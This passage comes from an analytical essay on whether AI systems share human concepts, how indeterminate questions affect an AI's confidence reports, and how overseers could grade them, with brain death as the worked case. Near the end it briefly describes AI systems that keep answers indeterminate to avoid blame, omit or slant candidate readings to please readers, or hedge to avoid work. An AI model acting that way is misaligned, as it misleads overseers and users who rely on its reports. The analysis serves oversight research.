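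The stronger hypothesis may still be true. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the way the correction treats the maximum over layers can remove the trend, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in both scale and what they compare, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus about what the models are converging on.

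Even undisputed agreement about nearest neighbours would not show that two models represent the same property. Suppose one model represents the objects in a town by mass and another represents them by weight. Every object has the same nearest neighbours in both, so the models match perfectly on this measure. But if objects on the Moon are included, the weight model places them next to objects on Earth with much less mass, while the mass model keeps them far apart. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the general point that two representations can match on one set of inputs and differ elsewhere. A claim of convergence therefore has to specify the inputs and what counts as a match.

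A further criticism draws on what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If part of a network responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, it could represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or it could represent anything that is a horse or a cow in the dark. This resembles the qua problem about pointing at a cat. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a rule for what a representation is about, researchers may mistake chance correlations for shared concepts. It recommends studying how a system uses its representations to carry out a task. Most tests have used still images and text, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends them to models that predict the effects of actions.

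Models' concepts could also match each other's but not ours. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a way to check this. If better models represent the true structure of the world more closely, and human brains represent it too, then the changes that make models' representations more alike should also make them match recordings of brain activity more closely. That would be better evidence for an overseer than agreement between two models, though it would still cover only the things in the sample. At best, the convergence results show that models have many of the same concepts, encoded differently. They do not rule out that a model has a different concept that agrees with ours on ordinary pictures and captions.

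### Predicting orbits without forces

Johannes Kepler could predict the motion of the planets well by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also makes stones fall. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns about the force. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet would stay where it was.

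Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to output the force between a planet and its sun, which by Newton's law depends only on their masses and the distance between them. A network that already relied on this law should have needed only a few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. A program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers found a different formula in each of five samples of its predictions. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where F is the force and m₁ is one of the masses, which leaves out distance. When they gave a simple method the true masses and positions, the same program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times.

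A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so a network may be unable to work out that mass from the planet's positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including the force at two points of each test orbit in the training data. The force at the other points differs only because the distance does.

They found something similar with the board game Othello. A transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move 99.9 per cent of the time. But when they trained such networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that still allowed the right set of legal moves. The networks seemed to group together positions that allow the same moves. Because of this missing distinction, a network may be unable to answer "Is there a black disc in the corner?", even though the question's truth conditions are unchanged.

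Othello also provides a clear example of a familiar concept encoded differently. Vafa and colleagues recall that earlier researchers who looked for the board inside such a network got different results depending on whether they described it by the colours of the discs or took into account whose turn it was. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the two descriptions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little noise during training, which kept small errors from building up. They then varied how many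 past positions the network could use.

When the network could use 100 past positions, a linear formula could recover the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal state almost exactly (an R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). When it could use only two positions, the result was reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. So the same kind of network learned something like Kepler's model or something like Newton's, depending on how many past positions it could use. The networks that could use more positions also predicted more accurately, which suggests that training for accuracy alone can favour Kepler's model.

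An ellipse and a force are not competing candidates for what one word refers to, even though the networks seem to have different ontologies for the same planets. Every sun in these simulations has the same mass, so a planet's acceleration can be calculated from its position. In suitable units it is 1/r², where r is the planet's distance from the sun. The question "How strongly does the sun pull on this planet?" therefore has the same answer whichever network we use. The network with Kepler's model is mostly missing the concept of force, but it has the information needed to calculate it.

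Questions in Kepler's terms are less safe. Suppose a passing star pulls a planet off course, and someone asks how long the planet's ellipse is. The planet no longer follows an ellipse, so the question has a false presupposition, like the question about the earth's speed through the ether. Liu and colleagues did not give the networks such a case, and they only speculate that a network with Newton's model would do better in unfamiliar situations.

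Both teams had to decide in advance which concepts to look for, and both acknowledge this limit. Like any test built on human labels, theirs could easily miss a concept in the network that differs from ours.

### Letting networks choose their own variables

An older line of work does not name the concepts in advance. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) gave a program only video of moving things, including flames and a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another). The program estimated how many variables were needed to describe each system and proposed sets of variables sufficient to describe it.

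A textbook describes a double pendulum by two angles and the speeds at which they change, but other variables describe the motion equally well. If the angles are 30 and 10 degrees, we could instead record their sum, 40, and their difference, 20, and calculate the angles from those. So a program can propose strange variables for a pendulum and still represent the familiar concepts in a different form, in which case the question "Is the upper arm vertical?" keeps its usual meaning.

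Flames have no short textbook list of variables to compare these with. The variables could be new concepts or a recoding of things physicists already measure, and we can't tell which just from their looking unfamiliar.

Later work has made such variables easier to use. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) requires them to change smoothly as the system moves. In *LyTimeT*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) tested a method on five synthetic and four real systems. By their measures, its variables were closer to the true ones than those of the comparison methods, and they stayed the same when the video's background changed. This suggests that earlier variables were strange partly because of the method used to find them. But researchers who score methods by closeness to known variables will tend to select methods that return known variables.

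In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) asked whether separately trained networks would settle on the same theory. Their "AI scientists" were small networks that differed only in their random starting points. Each learned a function S of a system's position x and velocity y, then predicted the acceleration by combining up to 172 ready-made terms built from x, y and the rates at which S changes.

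Physicists have two standard functions that can serve as S. The Hamiltonian H is usually the kinetic energy plus the potential energy, T + V, and the Lagrangian L is usually the difference, T − V. Both lead to the same motion. Fu and colleagues classified the networks by whether T and V entered S with the same sign or with opposite signs. After training on a spring or a simple pendulum, more than 90 per cent of the networks had learned something like the Hamiltonian. As Fu and colleagues added harder systems, the networks shifted towards the Lagrangian. On a double pendulum, the Lagrangian fitted a network's internal calculations with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the Hamiltonian.

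The two functions are a good example of one theory in two codes, since either determines the other. For one moving part,

H = y × ∂L/∂y − L

An overseer could still go wrong by misidentifying the quantity a network uses. As a pendulum swings without friction, its total energy T + V (kinetic plus potential) stays constant, but T − V is greatest at the bottom. Someone who took a network's S for the energy when it was T − V might conclude that the pendulum gains energy on the way down.

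Fu and colleagues conclude that two AI scientists agree, but their design makes some agreement likely. They chose the 172 terms themselves and described the systems in coordinates that suit the Lagrangian. They also compared 50 networks on internal quantities that add up to the predicted acceleration, and these quantities could hardly differ much between networks that all predict the acceleration correctly.

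Some networks fitted the spring and the pendulum but failed when Fu and colleagues added gravity between distant bodies. These networks had apparently learned theories that agreed with the correct one on the early systems but not on the later one, and no amount of testing on springs would have revealed the difference. Concepts can also agree on familiar cases and differ on new ones.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

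A system that has learned nothing from people seems the best place to look for concepts unlike ours. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero plans by exploring possible continuations of a game. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a direction v in the network's internal state that could explain the choice. If z⁺ is the internal state at some step of the preferred line and z⁻ the state at the same step of a rejected line, they required

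v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, while keeping as many entries of v as possible at zero. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.) Each such direction is a candidate concept.

They then kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero lacked but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A novelty test removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving about 17 in every 1,000.

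Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tried to solve puzzles based on some of the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. Based on the numbers of puzzles, together they solved about 13 out of 52 before studying the solutions and 24 out of 52 afterwards.

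That result is striking for players who already knew so much about chess, but the study was small. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. There was also no control group of grandmasters who studied ordinary AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues did make that comparison when they taught another network, and positions chosen for a concept worked better than random ones.

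The concepts may not have been foreign to human chess. The test of novelty compared AlphaZero's internal states during its own games with those during human games. It did not examine what people understand, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that seldom comes up. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that would weaken the black king's position much later. Schut and colleagues point out that provoking weaknesses with a bishop is an old idea. Its connection with a queen sacrifice several moves later seemed new. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly in which concepts it treats as relevant, since it gives less weight to material and more to space and active pieces.

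So the study mostly shows extra concepts or new combinations of old ones, which don't change the meaning of questions people already ask. Whether White can force a win depends on the rules of chess, however a player or a program thinks about the position. "Is the white king safe?" might be an exception. Players could mean that the king is sheltered behind its pawns or that no attack on it will succeed, and in ordinary games the two usually go together. But AlphaZero sometimes leaves its king in the centre because it has calculated that no attack will work. If that happened often enough, "safe" could refer to either condition, though nobody seems to have tested this.

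We also can't tell from the study how many of AlphaZero's concepts people would be unable to learn, because the first filter would have removed any concept that the student network could not learn. Many of the discarded candidates were probably trivial or applied to a single position, but we do not know how many.

### New words for AI concepts

Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero study, and two colleagues argue more broadly that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that we need new words to talk about the differences (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*). These would include words for human concepts that we want machines to learn, as well as words for the machines' own concepts, so that we can understand them.

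They give the example of a "sentiment neuron", a part of a language model whose activity rises and falls with how positive a text is. If we call it that, we will tend to assume it tracks what we mean by sentiment. A new label, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", reminds us that the match may fail in ways we have not yet found. This is good advice whether or not machine concepts turn out to be strange, because a familiar label makes it harder for an overseer to notice the errors they would want to find.

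Their stronger claim, that existing words are inadequate, is harder to accept. They consider the objection that we could always describe a machine concept in ordinary language, and reply that the description might be very long. Without the word "house", we would have to explain what we meant each time, and we could not easily form words like "houseboat". But in replying this way they concede that a description may exist. If it does, we can use the old vocabulary to state the truth conditions of sentences about the concept, and the new word is a convenience, though perhaps a very useful one. They also assume that human and machine concepts differ without establishing it, and they expect careful inspection to reveal differences even in concepts that seem to be shared.

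Their experiments add a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma, one of Google's language models, and train only the list of numbers that stands for the word. The training data are pairs of answers, one better than the other by some standard.

In one experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met the length requirements when the request used ordinary English, but met them much more often with the new word. In another experiment, the word stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, it had only about a 20 per cent chance of having guessed a randomly chosen number, whereas someone guessing at random would have a 69 per cent chance after ten. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

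These results are useful for controlling a model, but they are weak evidence of a conceptual gap. Gemma may well have had the concept of a 600-word answer but lacked the ability or the tendency to write one, just as a person can know what whistling is without being able to whistle.

In a third experiment, Hewitt and colleagues went in the other direction. They had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word for the answers it scored highly. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote one in effusive language. When asked for one that was extremely not "good", it refused to give a recipe and warned of hazardous ingredients. The average scores were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, respectively.

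The experiment does not show whether Gemma has a different concept of a good answer or just a different opinion about which answers are good. If its standard differs from ours, "good" in "Is this a good answer?" could refer to either standard, and the true answer could depend on which one is meant. But two people can also disagree about which answers are good while meaning the same thing by "good". To tell a different concept from a different opinion, we would want to see how Gemma's verdicts change when we give it more information about the answers or about what the reader wanted.

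### Do language models acquire our concepts with our words?

Unlike AlphaZero and the orbit transformers, most of the systems that people question in words learned from human language. This suggests a reply to the worry that their concepts differ from ours. To predict what people will write, a language model has to predict when they will call something a chair, an infection or a lie. A model that does this well across millions of contexts must have something that works like the human concept. It also learns how people explain and correct their words, so it has much more evidence about their concepts than a list of labelled examples would provide.

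Hewitt and colleagues argue against a related view, that the remaining gap will close as models grow. They say future systems will surpass people, which is likely to widen the gap because such systems will, by definition, do things we do not know how to do. This shows at most that the systems will have concepts we lack. They could still have ours too, just as a chemist who learns about electrons still knows what rust is.

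I think the reply is largely right about whether language models *have* human concepts, but whether they use them to predict the world is a separate question. Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of their orbit test on three leading language models of 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from each of five simulated solar systems, with the strength of the force at ten of the positions, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, but Vafa and colleagues did not tell them that the numbers were forces. So the models had the concept but failed to apply it to unlabelled data. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, and the result may not hold for them.

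A reporter that had learned from language could still be a human simulator. It could use "safe" exactly as people do, while a different part of the system predicted whether a bridge would fall.

A model that learns from language also learns whatever is unsettled in the meanings of its words. A model trained only on writing from before Newton would presumably learn to use "heavier" as people did then. If their use left open whether the word meant mass or weight, the model's would too, and its concept would match theirs. Today's language models can explain the difference, because their training data includes the physics. An overseer should worry more about distinctions that nobody has written about yet, because a system might learn one from data while still using our words.

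Researchers could imitate that situation by training networks on weighings in a single town, along with traders' remarks about which objects are heavier, and then on weighings from the Moon without any remarks. They could then ask each network which of two objects, one on the Moon and one on Earth, is heavier. If some networks went by mass and others by weight, they would give opposite answers to the same question, and the traders' remarks would not show that either answer was wrong.

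## Confidence when there may be no fact of the matter

Suppose someone who has never distinguished mass from weight asks an AI system whether a sealed crate on the Moon is heavier than a 10-kilogram object on Earth. The system doesn't know the crate's mass. It gives a probability of 0.6 to a mass above 61 kilograms, in which case the answer is "yes" whether "heavier" refers to mass or weight. It gives 0.1 to a mass below 10 kilograms, in which case the answer is "no" either way. It gives the remaining 0.3 to a mass in between, where the two readings give opposite answers.

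What probability should the system report for "yes"? That depends on whether one of the two answers is secretly correct when the readings disagree.

### Williamson's puzzle

Williamson's argument about Joe, who is moderately well off, applies to any question at all. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, it has four steps:

1. Joe is rich or he is not.
2. If he is rich, that is a determinate fact.
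3. If he is not rich, that is a determinate fact.
4. So there is a determinate fact about whether he is rich.

The same steps would prove that there is a fact about whether chocolate ice cream is better than coffee ice cream. A related argument concludes that every statement is true or false. Rumfitt traces it back to Aristotle in *Bivalence and Determinacy* and finds that it too relies on the law that either a claim or its negation holds.

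Williamson accepts the conclusion. On his epistemic view, there is a fact about whether Joe is rich even if we know everything about Joe's finances and still can't tell. The system should then report the probability that "yes" is true on the hidden meaning of "heavier". If it thinks "heavier" is equally likely to refer to mass or weight, it should divide the 0.3 equally between "yes" and "no" and report 0.75.

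Field objects that this treats borderline cases like the inside of a black hole, where we have no trouble believing that events may happen even though nobody outside could ever learn about them. Some defenders of the epistemic view reply that the two kinds of ignorance differ, because only physics prevents us from learning about the black hole, while our concepts prevent us from learning whether Joe is rich. Field answers that they cannot explain why our concepts would prevent this. If there is a fact about whether Joe is rich, our failure to detect it looks like a limitation of human faculties, and nothing in the concept of being rich would rule out a creature with better faculties.

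If the conclusion is false, at least one step of the argument must fail. In standard logic, we can't reject the first step without contradiction, because that means denying that Joe is either rich or not rich. We could decline to assert it, but people also do that when they lack information, so we would still need a word like "determinately" to say that Joe is a borderline case. Field therefore keeps the first step and denies that the second and third both hold in general. He then has to explain why, if the answer must be yes or no, it is pointless to wonder whether Joe is rich.

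### Field's degrees of belief

His explanation is that confidence works differently when a claim may be indeterminate. Let DA mean "it is determinate that A", and let P be an ordinary probability function. Field defines a person's degree of belief in A as

Q(A) = P(DA)

Confidence in a claim is thus confidence that it is determinately true, and confidence in its negation is confidence that it is determinately false. If q₀ is the probability that A is indeterminate, then

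Q(A) + Q(not-A) = 1 − q₀

For the crate, Q is 0.6 for "heavier" and 0.1 for "not heavier", which add up to 0.7. But Q is 1 for "heavier or not heavier", since that is true on both readings. So the usual rule for adding the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims fails here. The rule holds whenever q₀ is zero. Glenn Shafer developed functions of this kind in the 1970s for reasons unrelated to vagueness.

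The formula may also explain why Williamson's argument is tempting. Its conclusion, applied to the crate, gets a confidence of 0.7, and so do the second and third steps taken together. But people often judge an "if" sentence by supposing the first part is true and asking how confident they would then be in the second. On Field's account, to suppose that the crate is heavier is to suppose that it is determinately heavier, so each step seems certain. The conclusion does not follow from the steps when we read "if" this way.

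One might complain that Field explains what it is to *regard* a claim as indeterminate, but not what it is for a claim to *be* indeterminate. Field compares indeterminacy with chance, which nobody seems able to define in other terms either. We understand talk of chances because we know how beliefs about them should affect our confidence in particular outcomes.

The difference in confidence can affect what people do. The usual axioms of set theory leave open how many real numbers there are, and the continuum hypothesis is one answer. A mathematician whose confidence in the hypothesis and in its negation adds up to 1 will look for evidence about which is right. One whose confidence in each is near zero will think the search is misguided and both options are worth developing. Similarly, an overseer has no reason to reopen a crate that is known to have a mass of 30 kilograms.

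### Bets and rival attitudes

In *Vagueness and the Conceptual Role of Definite Truth*, Dietz objects that anyone with Field's degrees of belief can be made to lose money. Many philosophers identify a person's confidence in a claim with the price at which they would buy or sell a bet on it. Suppose the system sells a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the crate is heavier, and another for 10 cents that pays a dollar if it isn't. Someone who buys both spends 70 cents and is sure to collect a dollar, so the system loses 30 cents.

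This assumes that one of the tickets always pays. If the crate's mass is 30 kilograms, someone has to decide which one pays. If a ticket pays only when its claim is true on both readings, neither pays in this case, and 60 and 10 cents are fair prices. If the bookmaker instead cancels the bets and refunds the money, the fair prices are 0.6/0.7 and 0.1/0.7 of a dollar, or about 86 and 14 cents. So Field's numbers are unfair prices only under some rules for settling the bets.

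Dietz anticipates a similar reply, that bets on indeterminate claims are pointless because nobody can settle them. But nobody can settle bets about the inside of a black hole either, and Field wants ordinary probabilities there. To justify treating the two cases differently, Field seems to need the idea that only the question about the black hole has a factual answer, and the theory of confidence was meant to explain that difference.

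Dietz also points out that ordinary probability can already record the difference. Someone can give 0.5 to both "the coin will land heads" and "the coin is green", while being certain that the first is determinate and the second isn't. This is a good reason to doubt that we need a new kind of belief. Dietz's point makes little difference to the system's report, since 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 are ordinary probabilities of three possibilities and add up to 1.

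A more technical objection arises when it is unsettled whether a claim is indeterminate. This could happen if there were no fact about whether longitudinal mass is a candidate for Newton's "mass". Suppose a sentence is false without that candidate and indeterminate with it. Field's rule would assign zero to the sentence, to its negation, and to the claim that it is indeterminate. So the amount by which someone's combined confidence in a sentence and its negation falls short of 1 does not always measure how strongly they believe that the sentence is indeterminate. Dietz notes that a stronger logic for "determinately" would prevent this, but only by ruling out such cases.

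Field's rule also implies that someone certain that a claim is indeterminate should have no confidence in it. Santorio and Williams, in *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, find this implausible for many claims. Some philosophers think the future is open, so that it is now indeterminate whether you will catch this afternoon's train. If they are right, Field's rule would require you to have no confidence that you will catch it, which would make it hard to plan the day. Other philosophers recommend suspending judgement or having middling confidence. Nicholas Smith, for example, holds that confidence should match a claim's expected degree of truth. If "yes" is half true whenever the readings disagree about the crate, Smith's view again gives a confidence of 0.75.

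But Santorio and Williams show that zero confidence is surprisingly hard to avoid. They start from the principle that anyone who is certain of a claim should also be certain that it is determinate. It would be odd, after all, to stake everything on the crate's being heavier while suspecting that there is no fact about it. Now suppose you learned A and nothing else. You would be certain of A, and by the principle you would be certain of DA as well. So your confidence in DA *given* A must already be 1. If one claim is certain given another, you should be at least as confident in it as in the other. Therefore

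confidence in DA ≥ confidence in A

If you are certain that A is indeterminate, your confidence in DA is zero, so your confidence in A must be zero too.

One possible solution is that people can learn only perfectly determinate claims. Andrew Bacon argues against this because much of what we learn from our senses and from other people is vague. Santorio and Williams leave the puzzle open and allow that different kinds of indeterminacy may need different solutions. That seems right for these examples. By evening you will know whether you caught the train, so it makes sense to have some confidence now. No later discovery about a 30-kilogram crate will show that it was heavier in the old sense, although people may decide to use the word that way.

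### How a grading rule chooses the meaning

In training, a system doesn't have to resolve this dispute, because the grader does it. Suppose the system must report a single probability r for "yes", and a grader then marks the right answer as "yes" or "no". The penalty is the square of the difference between r and the mark, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0. If the chance of a "yes" mark is p, the expected penalty is

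p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

This is lowest when r equals p, so the best report is the probability that the grader will mark "yes".

| What the grader does when the readings disagree | Best report of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Marks "yes" | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 |
| Marks "no" | 0.6 |
| Picks at random | 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 |
| Leaves the case out | 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86 |

The system believes the same things about the crate in every row. But 0.9 is the probability that the crate has more mass than the object on Earth, and 0.6 is the probability that it has more weight. A grader who marks these cases "yes" has in effect decided that "heavier" means "more massive", perhaps without knowing the concept of mass. With that grader, the system's expected penalty would be 0.18 if it reported 0.6 and 0.09 if it reported 0.9. Training would therefore push it towards 0.9, although it had learned nothing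 new about the crate.

Someone who later relies on the answer can't see that this happened. Suppose they have a rope that can barely hold the 10-kilogram object on Earth, and want to hang the crate from it on the Moon. The chance that the crate is too heavy for the rope is 0.6, but the system's answer is 0.9.

Random marking doesn't favour either meaning, but it produces a number that is hard to interpret. A system would report 0.5 if it knew the crate's mass was exactly 30 kilograms, and also if it thought the mass was equally likely to be 5 or 80 kilograms. Opening the crate would settle the question only if the system was unsure of the mass.

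A report with all three probabilities distinguishes these situations. The system that knows the mass reports 0 for "true on every candidate", 0 for "false on every candidate" and 1 for "split", while the system without that knowledge reports 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A reader can calculate the figures in the table from a three-way report, but can't recover the report from one of those figures. For example, 0.75 could come from 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, or from 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

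A reader still can't tell from the three numbers which reading makes "yes" true in the split cases. They can tell from an answer that names the readings, such as "0.9 if you mean mass, 0.6 if you mean weight." *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends answers of this kind for questions that the facts alone don't settle. In its example, someone asks which of two students should get a scholarship, and a good answer names one student if academic merit matters most and the other if financial need does. The paper counts such an answer as conditionally correct if it follows from the facts and a criterion stated in the answer.

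It is hard to train an AI to give either kind of report if the graders don't know the distinction. For example, a grader who knows only the word "heavier" has no reason to mark any answer "split".

### Looking for a third value inside language models

If a language model's activations encoded whether a question is split, researchers might be able to read this from them instead of relying on graders. Several groups have trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to tell true statements from false ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained a probe with a third category, "neither".

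They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. For the third category, they invented names by recombining letter sequences from real ones, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and checked that the names were new. Many earlier probes used only the activations at the end of a statement and were built on the assumption that true and false lie at opposite ends of one line. The new probe uses the activations at every word or part of a word. It learns a separate direction for each of the three categories and combines them into three probabilities.

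The probe averaged 0.96 for cities, 0.79 for drugs and 0.87 for words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained it on one subject and tested it on another, the averages ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. Probes with a single true-false line often confidently classed the invented statements as true or false, even when they could abstain. The directions for true and false were far from exact opposites. Shifting a model's activations along the "true" direction affected the probability of correct endings differently from that of random endings, which suggests the models use this information when they produce text.

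The third value in these experiments, "neither", represents ignorance rather than indeterminacy. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad apply it to a statement when what the model has learned gives too little support to either the statement or its negation. They used invented names because no model could have learned anything about them. By contrast, a model can have learned everything relevant about a 30-kilogram crate and there can still be no single answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also mention contested and underspecified claims, which a true-false probe would misclassify, but their data contain none.

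The invented statements may also involve a different problem, because "Staakess" names nothing. Asking where it is resembles asking about phlogiston more than asking which object is heavier. A model can't distinguish an invented town from a small real one missing from its training data, so the probe may partly detect unfamiliar names.

We could separate ignorance from indeterminacy by giving a model more information. A reliable atlas would supply the missing facts about a small real town, but no measurement would settle whether the 30-kilogram crate is heavier. Researchers could train a probe on questions about unfamiliar towns, then test it on questions about crates after they have given the model the masses. If the probe still reported "neither", that category would cover more than missing information.

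Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared invented places with famous fictional ones, such as Bikini Bottom. Models have a lot of information about Bikini Bottom, though it is not a real city. The researchers gave 21 models a hundred statements of one kind, either invented or fictional, and then asked whether some true statements were correct. For cities, the models typically withdrew about half of their earlier correct "true" answers after reading invented statements, and 27 per cent after reading fictional ones.

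Dies and colleagues also retrained probes with the invented or fictional statements labelled as true. In every subject, less than 8 per cent of the probes' earlier correct verdicts changed. This may mean that the models' internal signals are steadier than their answers, but the comparison is uneven because retraining a probe does not change the model's activations, whereas adding a hundred statements to the prompt can.

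The withdrawn answers were spread unevenly across subjects. In an exploratory analysis, Dies and colleagues found obscure words among them in 15 of the 21 models, borderline classifications in 12, and places whose political status people classify differently in 6. An unstable answer can therefore come from a gap in the model's knowledge or from a word whose application is unsettled, and we can't tell which from the instability alone. The dataset labels one borderline statement, "A violin is a string," as true because its dictionary source lists a violin as a type of string, in the sense of a stringed instrument. A model may reject the statement because "string" more commonly means something else, not because it lacks information about violins.

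## How an overseer can ask, read and grade such questions

An overseer who finds that a word in a question has no settled meaning still needs an answer to act on. There are several ways to get one, and they are easiest to compare on the same question. "Is the patient dead?" is a good choice because doctors, judges and lawmakers have disagreed for more than half a century about what it means.

### How "dead" came apart

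For most of history, people had little reason to ask whether death was the loss of heartbeat, breathing or brain function. Breathing depends on signals from the brain, and the brain needs the blood that the heart and lungs supply, so when one failed, the others soon failed too. As Clinton explains in *Defining Death Anew* (2025), mechanical ventilators changed this by keeping blood moving through people whose brains had permanently stopped working.

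In 1958, a dispute over whether a married couple had died at the same moment reached the Supreme Court of Arkansas. Hugh Smith had died at the scene of a car crash, and his wife Lucy had died in hospital 17 days later without waking. A petitioner argued that they had died together because both lost the power to will in the crash. The court would not hear evidence for this and remarked that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead".

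*A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), by the Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School, proposed permanent coma as a new criterion of death. Doctors were to check that the patient did not respond even to intense pain, had no reflexes, and made no attempt to breathe when the respirator was off for three minutes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the result. Doctors were also to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out low body temperature and sedative drugs, which can produce a similar state.

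The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1980) is a model act that offered the US states a common rule. It counts a person as dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. A presidential commission endorsed the act in 1981, and Clinton counts 37 states that have adopted it.

The rule no longer matches what doctors do. According to *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis*, American neurologists' guidelines let doctors declare death while the brain still controls some hormones, although the act requires *all* brain functions to have stopped. The Uniform Law Commission's draft revision, *Uniform Determination of Death Act (20__)* (2023), offered the existing wording and an alternative that requires only permanent coma, no unaided breathing and no brainstem reflexes.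 NCBC and USCCB (2023), a Catholic bioethics centre and the US bishops' conference, objected that the alternative would replace whole-brain death with partial brain death. The commission paused work on the revision that year.

Suppose Ruth is permanently unconscious and on a ventilator. Her heart is beating and her brain still controls some of her hormones, but she has no brainstem reflexes. The table compares her with four other patients under the traditional criterion, the two brain criteria and the philosopher Robert Veatch's proposal that death is the permanent loss of consciousness.

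| Patient | Heart and breathing | Whole brain | Coma, breathing and reflexes | Consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart stopped yesterday | Dead | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| On a ventilator, no brain function | Alive | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| Ruth | Alive | Alive | Dead | Dead |
| Permanently unconscious, breathes unaided | Alive | Alive | Alive | Dead |
| Awake, on a ventilator | Alive | Alive | Alive | Alive |

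### Answer only if every candidate agrees

An AI system could follow Field's rule and answer "dead" or "alive" only when all the candidates agree. It would rarely have to withhold an answer. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024) report in *By Statute or by Common Law?* that doctors use brain criteria for less than 0.5 per cent of all deaths in the United States and about 2 per cent of those in hospitals.

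But the rule doesn't settle whether Ruth is dead, and her doctors still have to do something. If the ventilator stays on until somebody says "dead", declining to answer has the same effect as answering "alive". So the policy favours whatever happens by default, even though it looks neutral.

The verdict also depends on who writes the list, as it did with Newton's "mass". Alexander Capron and Leon Kass proposed in 1972 that doctors should use brain criteria only when artificial support rules out the traditional one. If we therefore drop the heart criterion for people on ventilators, a patient with no brain function is dead on every remaining criterion. Paul Byrne and two colleagues argued in 1979 that the brain must be destroyed, not just inactive. If we add their criterion, the same patient may again have no determinate status. A system that has learned to avoid blame could always add another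 candidate to keep the answer indeterminate, and one that has learned to please could leave out a candidate that conflicts with the answer people want.

### Name the candidates and answer for each

To give an answer that both a lawyer and a surgeon could use, the system could instead name the readings, as in the answer about the crate, and report that Ruth is alive by the heart and whole-brain criteria and dead by the other two.

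The drawback is that readers have to understand the criteria. Ruth's sister might take "alive by two criteria out of four" to mean that Ruth has an even chance of recovery, when Ruth will not wake up whichever criterion we use. The answer should therefore begin with the facts that are the same under every criterion, which are often what a frightened relative wants to know.

A list can also make unequal options look equal. No US state uses Veatch's criterion, and the model act's prefatory note explicitly rejects it. A system could also favor the criterion its reader would like, by listing it first and describing it most warmly, without writing a false sentence. And a list can be a way to avoid work. *XYBench* (2026), a test of how language models respond to misconceived requests, cites a 2025 finding that models hedge across the interpretations of a badly posed question instead of working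 out with the user which one matters.

### Choose the candidate that serves the asker

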